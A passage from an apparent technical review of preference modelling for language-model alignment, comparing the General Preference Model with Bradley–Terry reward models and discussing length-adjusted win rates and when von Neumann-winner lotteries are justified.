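Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model on four artificial data sets of 216 to 363 cases. They built cycles by using a different criterion for each pair, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. Their model got every case right, while a Bradley–Terry reward model scored between 50% and 63%. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the reward model was close to its ceiling of 67% in three of the four tests, although the paper compares its performance to random guessing. The results show that the new model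 can learn cycles, but not that ordinary comparison data contain many of them.

On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the General Preference Model scored 82.3% against 74.9% with a small base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with a larger one. These figures are for the best of four list lengths. The model's ability to represent cycles is unlikely to explain the difference, because RewardBench tests each pair of answers separately, and a single pair can't form a cycle.

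In a more useful experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences from each kind of model, keeping everything else the same. They used SPPO and their own variant, GPO, which replaces win rates with log-odds. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The starting model scored about 23% on both measures.

| Method and size of the model supplying preferences | Bradley–Terry, raw | General Preference Model, raw | Bradley–Terry, adjusted for length | General Preference Model, adjusted for length |
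|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion parameters | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| SPPO, 8 billion parameters | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO, 2 billion parameters | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| GPO, 8 billion parameters | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent a cycle, produced 84% to 96% of the gain in raw win rate. After the adjustment for length, it did better in all four settings. Training with the General Preference Model made answers 17% to 65% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these answers may cover more of what a prompt asks for, in which case the adjustment would penalise a real improvement. But the model with the longest answers fell from 8.0 to 7.5 out of 10 on another test, MT-Bench, after training. When Zhang and colleagues changed GPO to correct for length during training, the two kinds of model were almost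 level after one round, at 45.6% and 45.5% on the adjusted measure with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The SPPO experiments support the same conclusion. DPO's best result in Wu and colleagues' own runs was 7.1 points above the starting model, compared with 9.3 for Snorkel and 11.4 for SPPO. IPO, which doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, did worse than DPO. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the best and worst answers to each prompt instead of all five, the final score fell only from 28.5% to 28.3%, although a cycle requires at least three answers.

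Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from repeatedly generating new answers and training on them. Researchers would have to run the same number of updates on the first round's answers to separate the effect of fresh answers from that of extra training. They could test directly whether allowing for cycles helps by finding prompts on which people's preferences are cyclic and checking whether the gains are larger there. The experiments so far trained models that are now old and small, and used language models as judges, so they don't show whether people would prefer a current model trained this way.

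### When the best model answers by lottery

Liu and colleagues prove that if there are no ties, the solution of the unregularised game mixes answers if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always picks it. Otherwise, every answer loses to some other answer, so a model that always gives the same answer can be beaten, and the solution has to mix.

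Munos and colleagues see this mixing as a way to reflect different tastes. In their example, three groups each have one strong preference, and these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the solution gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. RLHF without a penalty always gives the same answer, and switches completely to another if the first group grows to just over a third. But the game protects a minority only when there is a cycle. With only two answers, its solution is always to give the one the majority prefers, as RLHF without a penalty does.

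Errors in the preference model can also produce a lottery. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and beats both B and C with probability 0.52, while B beats C with probability 0.6. If the model wrongly estimates that A beats C with probability 0.48, its estimates form a cycle. The solution then picks A only 71% of the time, and B and C 14% each. This lottery still wins 49.4% of the time against A, so the harm measured by win rate is slight. But the error of 0.04 gives 29% of users an answer that most people like less than A. False cycles from small panels of annotators can cause the same problem.

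When preferences really form a cycle, a lottery over the answers avoids choosing one arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues cite a further argument for the lottery, a 2016 result by Brandl and others that the von Neumann winner is the only solution that satisfies two consistency conditions. Roughly, if two groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when combined, and adding near-copies of one answer doesn't change the lottery's probabilities for the other answers.

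A lottery is still hard to defend when people expect the same treatment or when one answer is correct. It is also a poor substitute for finding out why preferences differ. The professor always meets her student at the nearest of three places, but the von Neumann winner picks each place with equal probability, so it would choose the nearest one only a third of the time.
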